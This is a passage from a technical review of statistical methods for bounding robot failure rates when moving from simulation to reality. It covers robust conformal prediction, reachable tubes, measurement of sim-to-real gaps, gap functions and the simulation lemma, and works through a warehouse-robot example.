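where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,r-t)$ is the number of failures in $n$ runs with failure rate $r-t$. This equals the ordinary limit plus $t$, so a tolerance of 0.01 raises the warehouse limit from 0.092% to 1.092%. They also correct a limit on the cost that a given share of runs stays within, which finance calls the value at risk. To cover 70% of real runs with a tolerance of 0.05, they use the limit for 75% of simulated runs. For the average cost, the correction assigns an extra share $t$ of the runs the worst possible cost.

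Their formulas also give the loss of confidence if engineers make no correction. Suppose the robot fails in 0.04% of simulated runs and 0.09% of real ones. If a company calculates an ordinary 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 10,000 simulated runs, that limit will be above the real rate only if at least 4 runs fail. The probability of this is about 57%, instead of the intended 95%.

Vincent and colleagues tested the theory on two robots in a physics simulator. One was the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, for which they bounded the value at risk. They computed the bound for one amount of randomness in the starting state and tested it under other amounts. They estimated each true value from 10,000 runs and recomputed the bound 1,000 times to measure how often it held. When the starts were more random than the bound assumed, it held less often, but never less often than the theory guarantees.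 When the starts were less random, the bound held more often, but the guaranteed rate still fell. It fell because the formula uses the largest gap anywhere between the two cost distributions, even if there is no harmful gap at the cost level that matters.

For the four-legged Ant, they bounded the probability of failure with tolerances of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The bound held with its stated confidence whenever the true failure probability exceeded the simulated one by no more than the tolerance. This confirms the mathematics, but the "real" robot in these tests was the same simulated robot with a different random start. The nonzero tolerances were also 25 to 75 times the warehouse robot's entire allowance.

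They acknowledge that choosing the tolerance "may be challenging" and suggest basing it on past experience or a comparison of simulated and real runs. If the cost only records whether a run failed, the tolerance is the unknown rise in the failure rate, so the formula cannot help find it. With a continuous cost such as clearance, safe runs also provide evidence, but the comparison needs a lot of data. Under the inequality that Vincent and colleagues use for average costs, 1,000 real runs determine the cost distribution only to within 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. A margin of 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million runs.

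### Conformal prediction and its robust form

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose the warehouse robot predicts where a worker will be one second from now. The company compares 99 earlier predictions with where the workers actually were and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 metres, the robot draws a circle of radius 0.6 metres around its next prediction.

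If the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the circle contains the worker with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The argument works for any predictor, although a poor one produces large circles. If the planner always keeps the robot outside the circle, the robot can collide with the worker only when the worker is also outside it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses such a region to trigger a safety override, which takes control if any outcome in the region would break a safety rule.

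The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the company might have collected, and an unlucky set can give lower coverage. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger guarantee, which sets the coverage and also states the confidence that the collected set achieves it. At 95% confidence, this guarantee needs at least 299 past cases for a miss rate of 1% and 2,995 for a miss rate of 0.1%. These numbers follow from the same formula as the bound for a clean test record, $(1-e)^N$, because both depend on the probability that $N$ sampled cases include no bad ones when bad cases occur at rate $e$.

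After a shift, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each place. But the probability that the worker is inside the circle falls by at most the total variation distance, because that distance limits how much any event's probability can change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for an unrelated use of the method. Robust conformal prediction compensates in advance by choosing a higher quantile. If the company wants 90% coverage at site B and the distance is at most 0.05, it uses the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th.

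The method also works with other measures of the family called f-divergences, which have the form

$$D(P_B\,\|\,P_A)=\int h\big(w(x)\big)\,p_A(x)\,dx$$

for a convex function $h$ with $h(1)=0$. Total variation uses $h(z)=\tfrac12|z-1|$, and chi-squared uses $h(z)=(z-1)^2$. Suppose that a region covers a share $\beta$ of outcomes at site A and that the divergence is at most $\tau$. The lowest coverage possible at site B is then the smallest $z$ for which

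$$\beta\,h\!\left(\frac{z}{\beta}\right)+(1-\beta)\,h\!\left(\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\right)\le\tau$$

The lowest possible coverage is $\beta-\tau$ for total variation and $\beta-\sqrt{\tau\beta(1-\beta)}$ for chi-squared. The chi-squared expression is the earlier failure-rate bound with coverage in place of failure. Engineers raise $\beta$ until the lowest possible coverage meets their target.

Rare failures cause the same difficulty here. If the total variation distance can be as large as 0.01, no finite region can guarantee a miss rate below 1%. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, a region can guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%, but only if it misses no more than about one outcome in 12,000 at site A. The company would need at least that many past cases to find such a region, and the region might be too large for the robot to plan a useful path around it.

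### Reachable tubes under a shift

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber–Physical Systems Under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) applies robust conformal prediction to whole runs. The method computes a set of states for each time step. Together, these sets form a reachable tube that should contain the machine's state throughout the run. If the tube contains no unsafe states, the probability of an unsafe run is at most the probability that the machine leaves the tube.

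They first train a neural network on simulator runs to predict an entire run from its starting state. A verification tool then computes a set that contains every prediction the network can make from the permitted starting states. To allow for prediction errors, they simulate further runs and record the largest error in each, after scaling positions, angles and speeds to make them comparable. They then widen the set by a robust quantile of these errors. Because they use the largest error in each run, this single margin covers all time steps together.

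The data processing inequality guarantees that computing a score from each run cannot increase the divergence between two sets of runs. So if the simulated and real runs are within a given divergence of each other, their prediction errors are too. Hashemi and colleagues can therefore measure the shift using a single number for each run.

They tested the method on a simulated 12-dimensional quadcopter over five seconds of flight and on an unstable mathematical system, the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator. To imitate the real world, they increased the random noise. The quadcopter's noise variance rose by factors of 1.8 and 2.2, and the oscillator's noise rose from a standard deviation of 0.10 to about 0.14. Each test used 10,000 simulated runs to set the error limit. The table of results by Hashemi and colleagues includes these shares of shifted runs whose prediction errors stayed within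 that limit:

| System | Allowed total variation | Measured total variation | Target coverage | Ordinary method | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, smaller shift | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 70.86% | 88.58% |
| Quadcopter, larger shift | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 49.64% | 80.50% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 55.73% | 95.87% |

The robust method met its target every time, and the ordinary method never did. For the oscillator, the robust method raised the share of runs inside the finished tube from 56.52% to 95.91%. For the quadcopter, both methods' finished tubes contained all 10,000 test runs because the verification step had already made them wider than necessary.

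The targets in these experiments allow 20% to 30% of runs to leave the tube, while the warehouse robot may fail in only 0.2% of runs. Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 runs to estimate each shift, even though they had reduced every run to one number. A company with 300,000 independent runs from site B would not need a bound on the shift. If none of those runs failed, the company could conclude directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate there is below 0.001%.

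### Methods from 2025 and 2026

A single total variation distance treats a slightly changed scenario like a completely new one. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of change. One parameter limits how far every score may move, and another limits the share of probability that may move anywhere. The robust region uses a higher quantile to cover the share that may move anywhere and adds a fixed margin for the small movements.

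In the warehouse, the corresponding limit on the failure rate is the rate of near misses at site A plus the share of scenarios that can change by any amount. If clearances change by at most 10 centimetres except in 0.05% of scenarios, the limit is 0.28% plus 0.05%, or 0.33%. Moving a robot to a new warehouse plausibly does change clearances a little in most scenarios and change a few scenarios completely.

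Long and colleagues compare conformal prediction, which corrects by using a higher quantile, with a method based on Wasserstein distance, which adds a margin to the quantile's value. The added margin can work better when large errors are rare and widely spaced, because a slightly higher quantile can then have a much larger value. But even without a shift, the margin needed for a guarantee depends on properties of the unknown distribution, such as the lowest value of its density. They write that engineers usually tune the margin instead, and so lose the guarantee.

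Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to make the shift smaller. They assume the environment varies with a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density, and train a generative model on how prediction errors depend on that quantity. During operation, the robot measures the current value, generates artificial errors to match and builds its regions from them. The robust correction then has to cover only the difference between the generated errors and the real ones.

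They simulated a vehicle sharing a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The ten test environments differed in where the obstacles were heading, and they trained the generative model on five of them. Both robust versions met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments, with nearly perfect safety. Regions built from the original environment alone led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned its whole path at the start. When it could replan at every step, it had far fewer collisions, even though the regions' coverage was still below the target. Replanning can therefore keep a robot safe after its statistical guarantee has failed, so an absence of collisions is weak evidence that the guarantee holds.

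With 500 to 1,000 artificial samples, the method takes under 500 milliseconds per planning step, compared with 42 milliseconds without them. Rahaman and colleagues consider this practical for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle's time step is only 125 milliseconds. They leave for future work obstacles that react to the vehicle, as warehouse workers often do.

Other work reduces the loss of coverage without assuming the worst case. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) combines density ratios with a training penalty that brings the old and new error distributions closer together. On six datasets, this method reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to as little as 3.2%, with prediction regions 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. This is useful for ordinary predictions, but a gap of 3.2 percentage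 points is 16 times the robot's allowance.

Real shifts can also be far too large for any of these corrections. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tested models that estimate a spacecraft's orientation from camera images. One model's regions, calibrated on 1,000 synthetic images for 90% coverage, contained the true orientation in only 9% to 13% of real images lit by a lamp that imitates the sun. Coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance, so that distance must have been at least roughly 0.77. To restore 90% coverage, each region would need to include about 78% of all possible orientations, so an operator would learn almost nothing from it.

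### Estimating the size of a shift

All of these guarantees need an upper limit on the shift. Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They suggest estimating it from a few runs in the new environment or from the generative model's error on new data. For an environment with no data, they combine data from the most similar known environments. This assumes that the new environment resembles those known ones, which might not be true of a new warehouse.

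To estimate density ratios, the company can use the classifier method from the previous section. If the classifier gives a probability $c(x)$ that scenario $x$ came from site B, and it trained on $n_A$ and $n_B$ scenarios from the two sites, then

$$w(x)\approx\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}\cdot\frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

The company can then estimate the new failure rate by weighting each old failure by its ratio:

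$$\hat r_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,f(x_i)$$

For the warehouse robot, only the four collisions give nonzero terms. If their ratios are 0.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the estimated rate is 0.08%. If the last ratio should have been 30, the corrected estimate is 0.35%. The estimate depends entirely on the classifier's accuracy at those four points.

The problem grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose that each variable that describes a scenario is independent, follows a bell curve and has an average that differs between the sites by a tenth of a standard deviation. For $d$ variables, the chi-squared divergence is

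$$\chi^2=e^{0.01d}-1$$

With one variable, the divergence is 0.01. With 100 variables, it is 1.7, which raises the limit on the failure rate from about 0.4% to about 4%. With 1,000 variables, the divergence is about 22,000 and the limit exceeds 100%. The reweighted estimate also becomes less precise, because $n$ old runs provide only about as much information as $n/(1+\chi^2)$ new ones. With 1,000 variables, all 10,000 old runs together provide less information than one new run. A camera image has far more than 1,000 pixels, and most of the differences between two warehouses, such as the colour of the boxes, may have no effect on safety.

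Engineers can therefore measure the shift in a few variables that matter, such as how fast workers move and how far away they are when they appear. The result is never larger than the shift measured over all variables. But it gives a valid bound only if the robot's chance of failure, given those variables, is the same at both sites. If engineers leave out floor friction and the floor at site B is slippery, the measured shift may be almost zero while the robot fails much more often. Comparing the cost-function values of complete runs avoids this assumption, but is possible only after the robot has started working at site B.

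A classifier also gives only a lower limit on the shift, but limiting the rise in the failure rate requires an upper one. If the classifier can tell the two sites apart with 55% accuracy on equal numbers of new examples from each, the total variation distance between them must be at least about 0.10. If its accuracy is 50%, the sites may be identical or the classifier may have missed the difference.

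At the largest total variation distance that the warehouse robot can tolerate, 0.00108, even the best possible classifier would be only 50.054% accurate. The company would need more than two million recorded scenarios to distinguish this from guessing. In contrast, about 1,500 independent runs at site B without a failure would show directly, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

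## How is the difference between the modelled machine and the real one measured?

The bounds in the previous section assume that a given scenario ends the same way whenever it occurs. This assumption fails if the real robot does not act like its model, and the resulting difference is the behaviour gap. The direct way to bound this gap is to run the real robot, which is slow. In the earlier example, 0.03 percentage points of the warehouse robot's allowance were for the behaviour gap, and showing that a failure rate is below 0.03% takes about 10,000 real runs without a collision.

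Engineers therefore often measure something smaller. They start the model and the machine in the same state, give both the same command, wait for one time step and measure how far apart the two end up. This distance is the one-step gap. For a state $s$ and a command $u$, it is

$$\Delta(s,u)=\lVert m(s,u)-\hat m(s,u)\rVert$$

where $m$ gives the real machine's next state and $\hat m$ the model's. A trial takes seconds and puts nobody in the robot's way.

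### The largest gap in N trials

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, would like to know the largest gap over all states and commands. No finite number of trials can reveal it, so they draw $N$ random pairs of state and command and take the largest gap they observe. They prove that this value covers the gap in a new random trial with probability at least $1-e$, at confidence

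$$1-(1-e)^N$$

This formula is the same as the one for a clean test record, because the largest observed gap is too small to serve as the bound only if all $N$ trials missed the largest gaps, those that occur with probability $e$.

Akella and colleagues get the result from scenario optimisation, a method for choosing the best solution that satisfies every sampled constraint and then limiting the probability that a new sample violates it. Here the solution is a single number $r$, each trial adds the constraint that $r$ is at least the measured gap, and the best solution is the smallest such $r$. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give a version that also allows engineers to discard outliers. With $d$ numbers to choose and $k$ discarded trials, the confidence is at least

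$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}e^i(1-e)^{N-i}$$

When there is one number to choose and no trials are discarded, this is the earlier formula, so 99% coverage at 95% confidence again takes 299 trials. If a sensor glitch produces one very large gap, the company may drop it, but it then needs 473 trials in total. O'Sullivan and colleagues also show that conformal prediction, which ranks past errors, is a scenario program with one number to choose, so the same mathematics applies to both the robot's circle around a worker and the largest one-step gap.

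Suppose the company drives its robot to random places at site A, gives it a random command for a tenth of a second, and then compares its position with the model's prediction. In 300 trials, the largest difference is 4 millimetres. The company can say, at 95% confidence, that at least 99% of such steps end within 4 millimetres of the prediction.

### Verifying a controller against an enlarged model

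Akella and colleagues use the measured gap to enlarge the model. At every step they add a random disturbance no larger than the gap, so the real machine's next state is probably one the enlarged model can reach. They then run a controller in this enlarged model in many random test scenarios. If none of 300 runs fails, the controller succeeds in at least 99% of such scenarios, again at 95% confidence.

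The difference was measured on two real platforms, the small wheeled robots in Georgia Tech's Robotarium laboratory and a four-legged walking robot. Both were modelled as a unicycle, a point that drives forward and turns. The four-legged robot's walking software runs 1,000 times a second and the unicycle model runs ten times a second, so one step of the model covers 100 steps of the software.

The Robotarium experiment collected 2,400 observations and used the first 600 to measure the gap between the model and the real robots. The largest gap among those 600 was 0.198. By the theorem, at least 99.5% of trials will have a gap no larger than this, with 95% confidence. The full set of 2,400 was consistent with that bound, as its 99.5th percentile was below 0.198. The quadruped experiment used 100 observations, enough to cover 97% of trials at the same confidence.

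The figure of 0.198 combines an error in position, in metres, with an error in heading, in radians. These robots drive at most 7 millimetres in one step of 0.033 seconds, so most of the gap is probably error in heading. But the enlarged model allows any disturbance up to 0.198, including a sideways jump of nearly 20 centimetres. Separate limits for the two position errors and the heading error would avoid this, but choosing three limits instead of one raises the number of trials needed for 99% coverage from 299 to 628.

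The controllers had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The Robotarium scenarios had ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones, and the quadruped scenarios had five fixed ones. Akella and colleagues went through at least ten sets of controllers for each platform before settling on one that passed. Repeated attempts weaken the result, because if ten bad controllers each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Testing each final controller in a further 20,000 simulated scenarios removes most of this doubt.

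The controllers then ran on the hardware without further tuning. All 40 random tests on the Robotarium succeeded, as did all 10 on the quadruped. At 95% confidence, these results only show that the failure rate is below 7.2% on the Robotarium and below 25.9% on the quadruped.

The theorems do not establish the "arbitrarily high probability" of safe behaviour on hardware that the abstract claims. One covers a single step of the real machine and the other covers whole runs of the enlarged model, but the paper has no theorem connecting the two results. It says only that a controller that does well in the enlarged model "should likely" do well on the machine.

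The verification draws each disturbance at random, equally in all directions, so the disturbances largely cancel. A real robot with one worn wheel errs in the same direction every time. With a gap of 4 millimetres per step and no correction by the controller, random disturbances move the warehouse robot about 2 centimetres off course in 50 steps, while a constant error moves it 20 centimetres. To cover the worn wheel, the company would have to verify the controller against the worst sequence of disturbances rather than a typical one.

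### Fifty steps instead of one

A guarantee for one step also weakens quickly over a run. If each step has a 1% chance of exceeding the measured gap, the chance that at least one of 50 steps exceeds it can be as high as 50%. This limit, called a union bound, is the sum of the chances for each step, and it holds however the steps depend on each other. So 300 trials guarantee 99% coverage of one step but only 50% coverage of a five-second run of 50 steps.

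To cover all 50 steps with probability 99%, the company must show that the risk per step is at most 0.02%. That takes about 15,000 trials, or some 42 hours at ten seconds each. To show that the risk for the whole run is within the 0.03% reserved for the behaviour gap, it needs about 500,000 trials, 50 times as many as the 10,000 clean runs that would show this directly. The one-step method is still safer to carry out, and engineers can reuse the measurements when they redesign the controller.

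The union bound is pessimistic, and *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls it naive. One alternative is to record only the largest deviation in each run, as Hashemi and colleagues did for reachable tubes, so that each run counts as one trial. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, do this with 100 planning problems, each a random layout of obstacles with a start and a goal. For each problem, they compute ten command sequences that work in the model, run them on the "true" system and record the single largest deviation. The 91st smallest of the 100 results bounds the deviation in a new problem with 90% probability, apart from the error introduced by testing only ten sequences. The planner then keeps at least that distance from every obstacle.

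For a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, every plan the method returned at the 90% setting succeeded. Plans made without accounting for the model's error succeeded about 55% of the time. Both "true" systems in the study were simulations.

If the company measured whole runs, it would need 300 trials instead of 15,000. But deviations accumulate over a run, so the robot has to stay farther from everything. The guarantee also covers only problems drawn from the same distribution as the 100, so it would not extend to a new warehouse with narrower aisles.

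### Trial states and the states that a controller visits

The coverage of a one-step gap is an average over the states and commands in the trials. Akella and colleagues chose positions and commands uniformly at random, but a controller in use does not. Suppose hard braking at full speed makes up 0.5% of the warehouse trials. A guarantee of 99% coverage can be true even if the gap is too small for every case of hard braking. But the robot brakes hard each time a worker steps out in front of it, so the guarantee may fail in the runs where a collision is possible.

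One correction uses the density ratio. If the controller visits each combination of state and command at most $M$ times as often as the trials did, the uncovered share is at most $Me$. The controller in this example might brake hard ten times as often as the trials did, which would raise the uncovered share from 1% to as much as 10%. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) instead assumes that the distribution of errors changes only gradually from one state to the next, so the loss of coverage at a new state depends on how close the tested states are.

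Any change to the controller changes the states that the machine visits. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) treats the general problem, in which the chosen solution alters the distribution that produces the samples. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, deal with it by repeating the measurement. They enlarge a model until it encloses everything they have measured on the real machine, then design a controller for the enlarged model. They run the machine with that controller and check whether the model also encloses the new measurements. If any fall outside, they add the new measurements to the data and start again.

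One study compared six models of a real industrial arm with six joints and found that much of the apparent gap between model and machine came from effects that a better model could include. For the first joint, the size of the enclosure needed, summed over time, was 0.0322 when the model covered only the joints. It fell to 0.0022 when the model also included the communication delay and the software that estimates velocity.

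Liu and colleagues also report that overly simple models often led the design procedure to choose controllers that would have made the real arm unstable. The tests had not excited the motions that mattered, so the enclosure did not include them. Deliberately exciting those motions could damage the arm or hurt the operator.

Contact is a particularly difficult case because the forces on the robot change abruptly when it touches something. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) extend the enclosure method to contact by adding uncertainty to the transition from free motion. They had two real arms hit a rigid surface at seven speeds from 0.10 to 0.25 metres per second, five times at each speed. The resulting model has to enclose the recorded impacts, but it may not enclose an impact outside that speed range, such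 as one at 0.4 metres per second.

### Gaps that depend on the state and the command

If a model is accurate at walking pace but poor in fast turns, a single bound on the gap is looser than necessary at walking pace. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) instead uses a simulation-gap function $\gamma(s,u)$ to bound the gap for each state and command. Each component of the state, such as position or heading, has its own function.

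They build the function from simple expressions called basis functions, for example a constant, the speed and the square of the speed:

$$\sum_{l} q_l\,p_l(s,u)$$

The $p_l$ are the basis functions and the $q_l$ are their weights. To find the weights, they lay a grid of sample states over the machine's operating range, so that every state lies within a distance $h$ of a sample. At each sample they try every permitted command and record the gap. An optimiser then chooses weights that minimise the sum's largest value while keeping the sum at or above every recorded gap.

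This leaves the space between the samples. Suppose that the true gap changes by at most $L_1$ for each unit of distance between states, and the weighted sum by at most $L_2$. For a state $s$ whose nearest sample is $s_r$,

$$\Delta(s,u)\le \Delta(s_r,u)+L_1h\le \sum_l q_l\,p_l(s_r,u)+L_1h\le \sum_l q_l\,p_l(s,u)+(L_1+L_2)h$$

The last expression is the gap function. A finer grid makes the added term smaller. On a simulated pendulum, the largest value of the gap function for angular velocity fell from 0.203 to 0.056 when the spacing $h$ shrank from 0.011 to 0.0022.

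Sangeerth and colleagues designed controllers with and without the gap function for this pendulum and for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, both in physics simulators. Without the gap function, the pendulum left its permitted range and the TurtleBot hit an obstacle, but both met their specifications when it was included.

They describe the result as having "100% correctness guarantees", in contrast to the probabilistic guarantee of Akella and colleagues. The guarantee is only as reliable as their estimates of $L_1$ and $L_2$, which come from a finite set of samples. If the gap has a sharp peak between two samples, the estimates miss it. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the user to supply such a limit, because observations alone cannot rule out arbitrarily large errors in regions without data.

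The grid also grows quickly with the number of state variables. With ten values per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 100 samples and a quadcopter with twelve needs a trillion.

The choice of basis functions is another weak point, since a poor choice makes the limit much larger than it needs to be. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network instead. For a simulated wheeled robot that can move in any direction, the network's value for one position coordinate was at most 0.11 metres. The term for the space between samples added about 0.2 metres, mostly because they allowed the network a steep slope. The total is about as far as the robot can drive in one step of 0.3 seconds.

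### When the simulator is random

The gap functions of 2024 assume that the same state and command always lead to the same next state, but in simulators with realistic sensors and motors, the next state can vary. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, ran the TurtleBot 1,000 times from the same starting point with a controller designed by the 2024 method. It collided in 44 runs, a failure rate of 4.4% that a single successful run, like the one in the 2024 paper, could not have revealed.

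The new method runs each sampled combination of state and command 1,000 times and compares the model's prediction with the average result. It then adds a margin for the error in that average, calculated with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. The TurtleBot controller designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same start. The stated guarantee is 95.95% for this robot and 93.8% for the pendulum.

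These percentages express how confident we can be that the gap function is correct when it is based on random samples. They are not the probability that a run is safe. The gap function limits the distance between the model's prediction and the average next state, so Sangeerth and colleagues claim safety only for the expected trajectory, which is the average over many runs. They leave individual runs to future work.

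The average path over many runs can be safe even if every run ends in a collision. Suppose the warehouse robot aims for the middle of a one-metre opening between two racks. If it drifts 60 centimetres to the left in half of its runs and 60 centimetres to the right in the others, it hits a rack every time, but its average path goes through the middle of the opening.

Even the claim about the average run needs a further argument, because the theorem limits the average next state only from one known state. After the first step, different runs are in different states and the controller gives them different commands. The average of their next states then generally differs from the next state that would follow from their average state.

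A guarantee for single runs would also have to limit the spread around the average. Chebyshev's inequality can do this, but the resulting bound is loose. With the paper's variance limit for the TurtleBot's position, it places the robot within 84 centimetres of its average next position with 99% probability, although the robot can drive only 1 centimetre in one step of 0.01 seconds. The 1,000 runs without a failure are better evidence, since they show directly, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate from that starting point is below 0.3%.

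The proof of the stated guarantee also applies the limit from Chebyshev's inequality to all combinations of state and command at once, but the inequality limits the chance of a misleading average for only one combination. With the paper's printed variance limits, the formula gives a guarantee of about 57% for the TurtleBot instead of the stated 95.95%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

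The gap is also puzzlingly large. For each position coordinate it is about 0.112 metres per step, eleven times as far as the robot can drive in that time. If a disturbance could push the robot that far at every step, no controller could guarantee that it would reach the target. The printed constants give about 0.022 metres for the first coordinate, which is still twice as far as the robot can drive in a step. The controller therefore probably succeeds in simulation more because the disturbances are much smaller than the limit than because of the guarantee.

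At the stated spacing, the samples must include at least five million states, each with 441 commands and 1,000 repetitions, for a total of more than two trillion simulated steps. Sangeerth and colleagues report 8.7 hours of data collection on one desktop computer. Collecting that much data in that time seems possible only with a shortcut, such as treating every position on an empty floor alike.

All three papers on gap functions compare a mathematical model with a simulator, and none measures a real machine. They assume the simulator is close to reality, and the 2026 paper leaves measurements with real-world data to future work. If the simulator gives the wheels too much grip, the gap function contains the same error.

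A company that used this method would still have to measure the gap between the simulator and its robot and add it to the gap between the model and the simulator. It would have to take those measurements on the floor where the robot will work, because trials on the rough concrete of site A cannot establish with certainty how the wheels will behave on the smoother floor of site B. At ten seconds each, 300 new trials at site B would take 50 minutes and cover only one step.

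## How do small errors grow over a run, and can a safety proof be carried across?

In the trials at site A, nearly every 0.1-second step ended within 4 millimetres of the model's prediction. Each step in a run begins where the last one ended, so new errors add to the existing gap between the predicted and actual positions. The motion itself may also widen or narrow that gap during each step.

Let $m$ and $\hat m$ give the next state of the real machine and of its model, now with the same controller running in both. If $e_t$ is the distance between the two after $t$ steps, then

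$$e_{t+1}=\lVert m(s_t)-\hat m(\hat s_t)\rVert\le\underbrace{\lVert m(s_t)-\hat m(s_t)\rVert}_{\text{at most } d}+\underbrace{\lVert \hat m(s_t)-\hat m(\hat s_t)\rVert}_{\text{at most } L\,e_t}$$

The first term is the one-step gap. The second is the old difference after the model has multiplied it by at most $L$, the model's Lipschitz bound. If both start in the same state, the difference is at most $d$ after one step, $d+Ld$ after two, and after $T$ steps

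$$e_T\le d\,(1+L+\dots+L^{T-1})=d\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

For $L=1$ the sum is simply $Td$. The value of $L$ matters far more than the size of the one-step gap:

| $L$ | Limit after 50 steps, $d$ = 1 mm | Limit after 50 steps, $d$ = 4 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm | 4 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.1 | 1.2 m | 4.7 m |

If the run lasts 100 steps instead, with a limit of 1 millimetre on the error at each step, the limit on the total difference stays at 1 centimetre for $L=0.9$ and rises to 138 metres for $L=1.1$. When $L$ is below 1, the difference can never exceed $d/(1-L)$, however long the run. A controller that steers back towards a planned path and removes a tenth of any deviation at each step gives $L=0.9$. Such a controller makes a move to a new site much easier. The $L$ in the derivation belongs to the model, so it stays the same at site B, and the company has to find only the new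 $d$.

The limit for $L=1.1$ can be far above the actual growth. *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (Nadali, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses that value for a simple car that moves at constant speed in steps of 0.1 seconds. Over 50 steps, the limit allows an initial difference to grow 117-fold. But if two such cars receive the same steering commands, the difference in their headings stays constant and their positions drift apart steadily, so the overall difference grows at most sixfold.

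The limit for $L=0.9$ can be too low, because few controllers pull trajectories together everywhere. When a worker stands in the robot's path, a difference of a millimetre can change whether the robot passes on the left or the right, and the two trajectories then separate quickly. The formula also needs a $d$ that holds at every step, but the 300 trials covered only 99% of steps.

If the company has such a limit, it can use the distance to estimate a failure rate by counting near misses, as in the earlier clearance example. Suppose the real robot stays within 4 centimetres of the simulated one and workers move the same way in both. If no more than 12 of the 10,000 simulated runs had less than 4 centimetres of clearance, the 95% limit on the failure rate is at most 0.194% and the robot still passes.

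### The simulation lemma

When wheels slip by a random amount, the same command can lead to different next states, and the model predicts a distribution instead of a single state. Let $v$ be the largest total variation distance between the real and modelled distributions of the next state, over all states and commands. Then, over $T$ steps,

$$r_{\text{real}}\le r_{\text{model}}+T\,v$$

The reason is that we can turn a run produced by the model into a run of the real machine by replacing one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of failure by at most $v$, so all $T$ replacements change it by at most $Tv$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this result the simulation lemma, and usually state it for rewards. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) first bounds the change by the distance between the distributions of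 whole runs, then splits that distance into errors at single steps.

The warehouse robot has about 0.11 percentage points left for the behaviour gap and the environment gap together. Even if the behaviour gap used all of that, $v$ could be at most 0.000022 for a run of 50 steps. With only the 0.03 points reserved earlier for the behaviour gap, the limit would be 0.000006.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002 and show that the usual version overstates how errors accumulate. It lets the model lose a share $v$ of the total probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. In fact, the two distributions keep at least a share $1-v$ of their remaining overlap at each step. The rise in the failure rate is therefore at most

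$$1-(1-v)^T$$

This is the tightest bound possible from $v$ alone. If the modelled robot never fails and the real one breaks down with probability $v$ at each step, the real failure rate equals this expression.

For $v=0.05$ and 50 steps, the better formula lowers the bound from a meaningless 250% to 92%. For $v=0.00002$, both formulas give 0.1%, so the better one does not help a robot with a strict safety limit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how engineers train the simulator, because tighter analysis of the same errors would help little.

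Measuring errors by distance can help, because total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the robot and its model are both deterministic and their next positions differ by 1 millimetre, $v$ is 1. If both positions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and their averages differ by 1 millimetre, $v\approx0.04$, and the failure rate could rise by 87 percentage points over 50 steps. Reducing $v$ to 0.00002 would require the averages to agree to within 0.0005 millimetres. Yet with $L=0.9$, this robot would never be more than 1 centimetre from its model if both received the same random disturbances.

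The simulation lemma is better suited to rare, large errors. If the model is perfect except that a real wheel locks once in 50,000 steps, $v$ is 0.00002, and the limit of 0.1% is reasonable.

### Barrier functions

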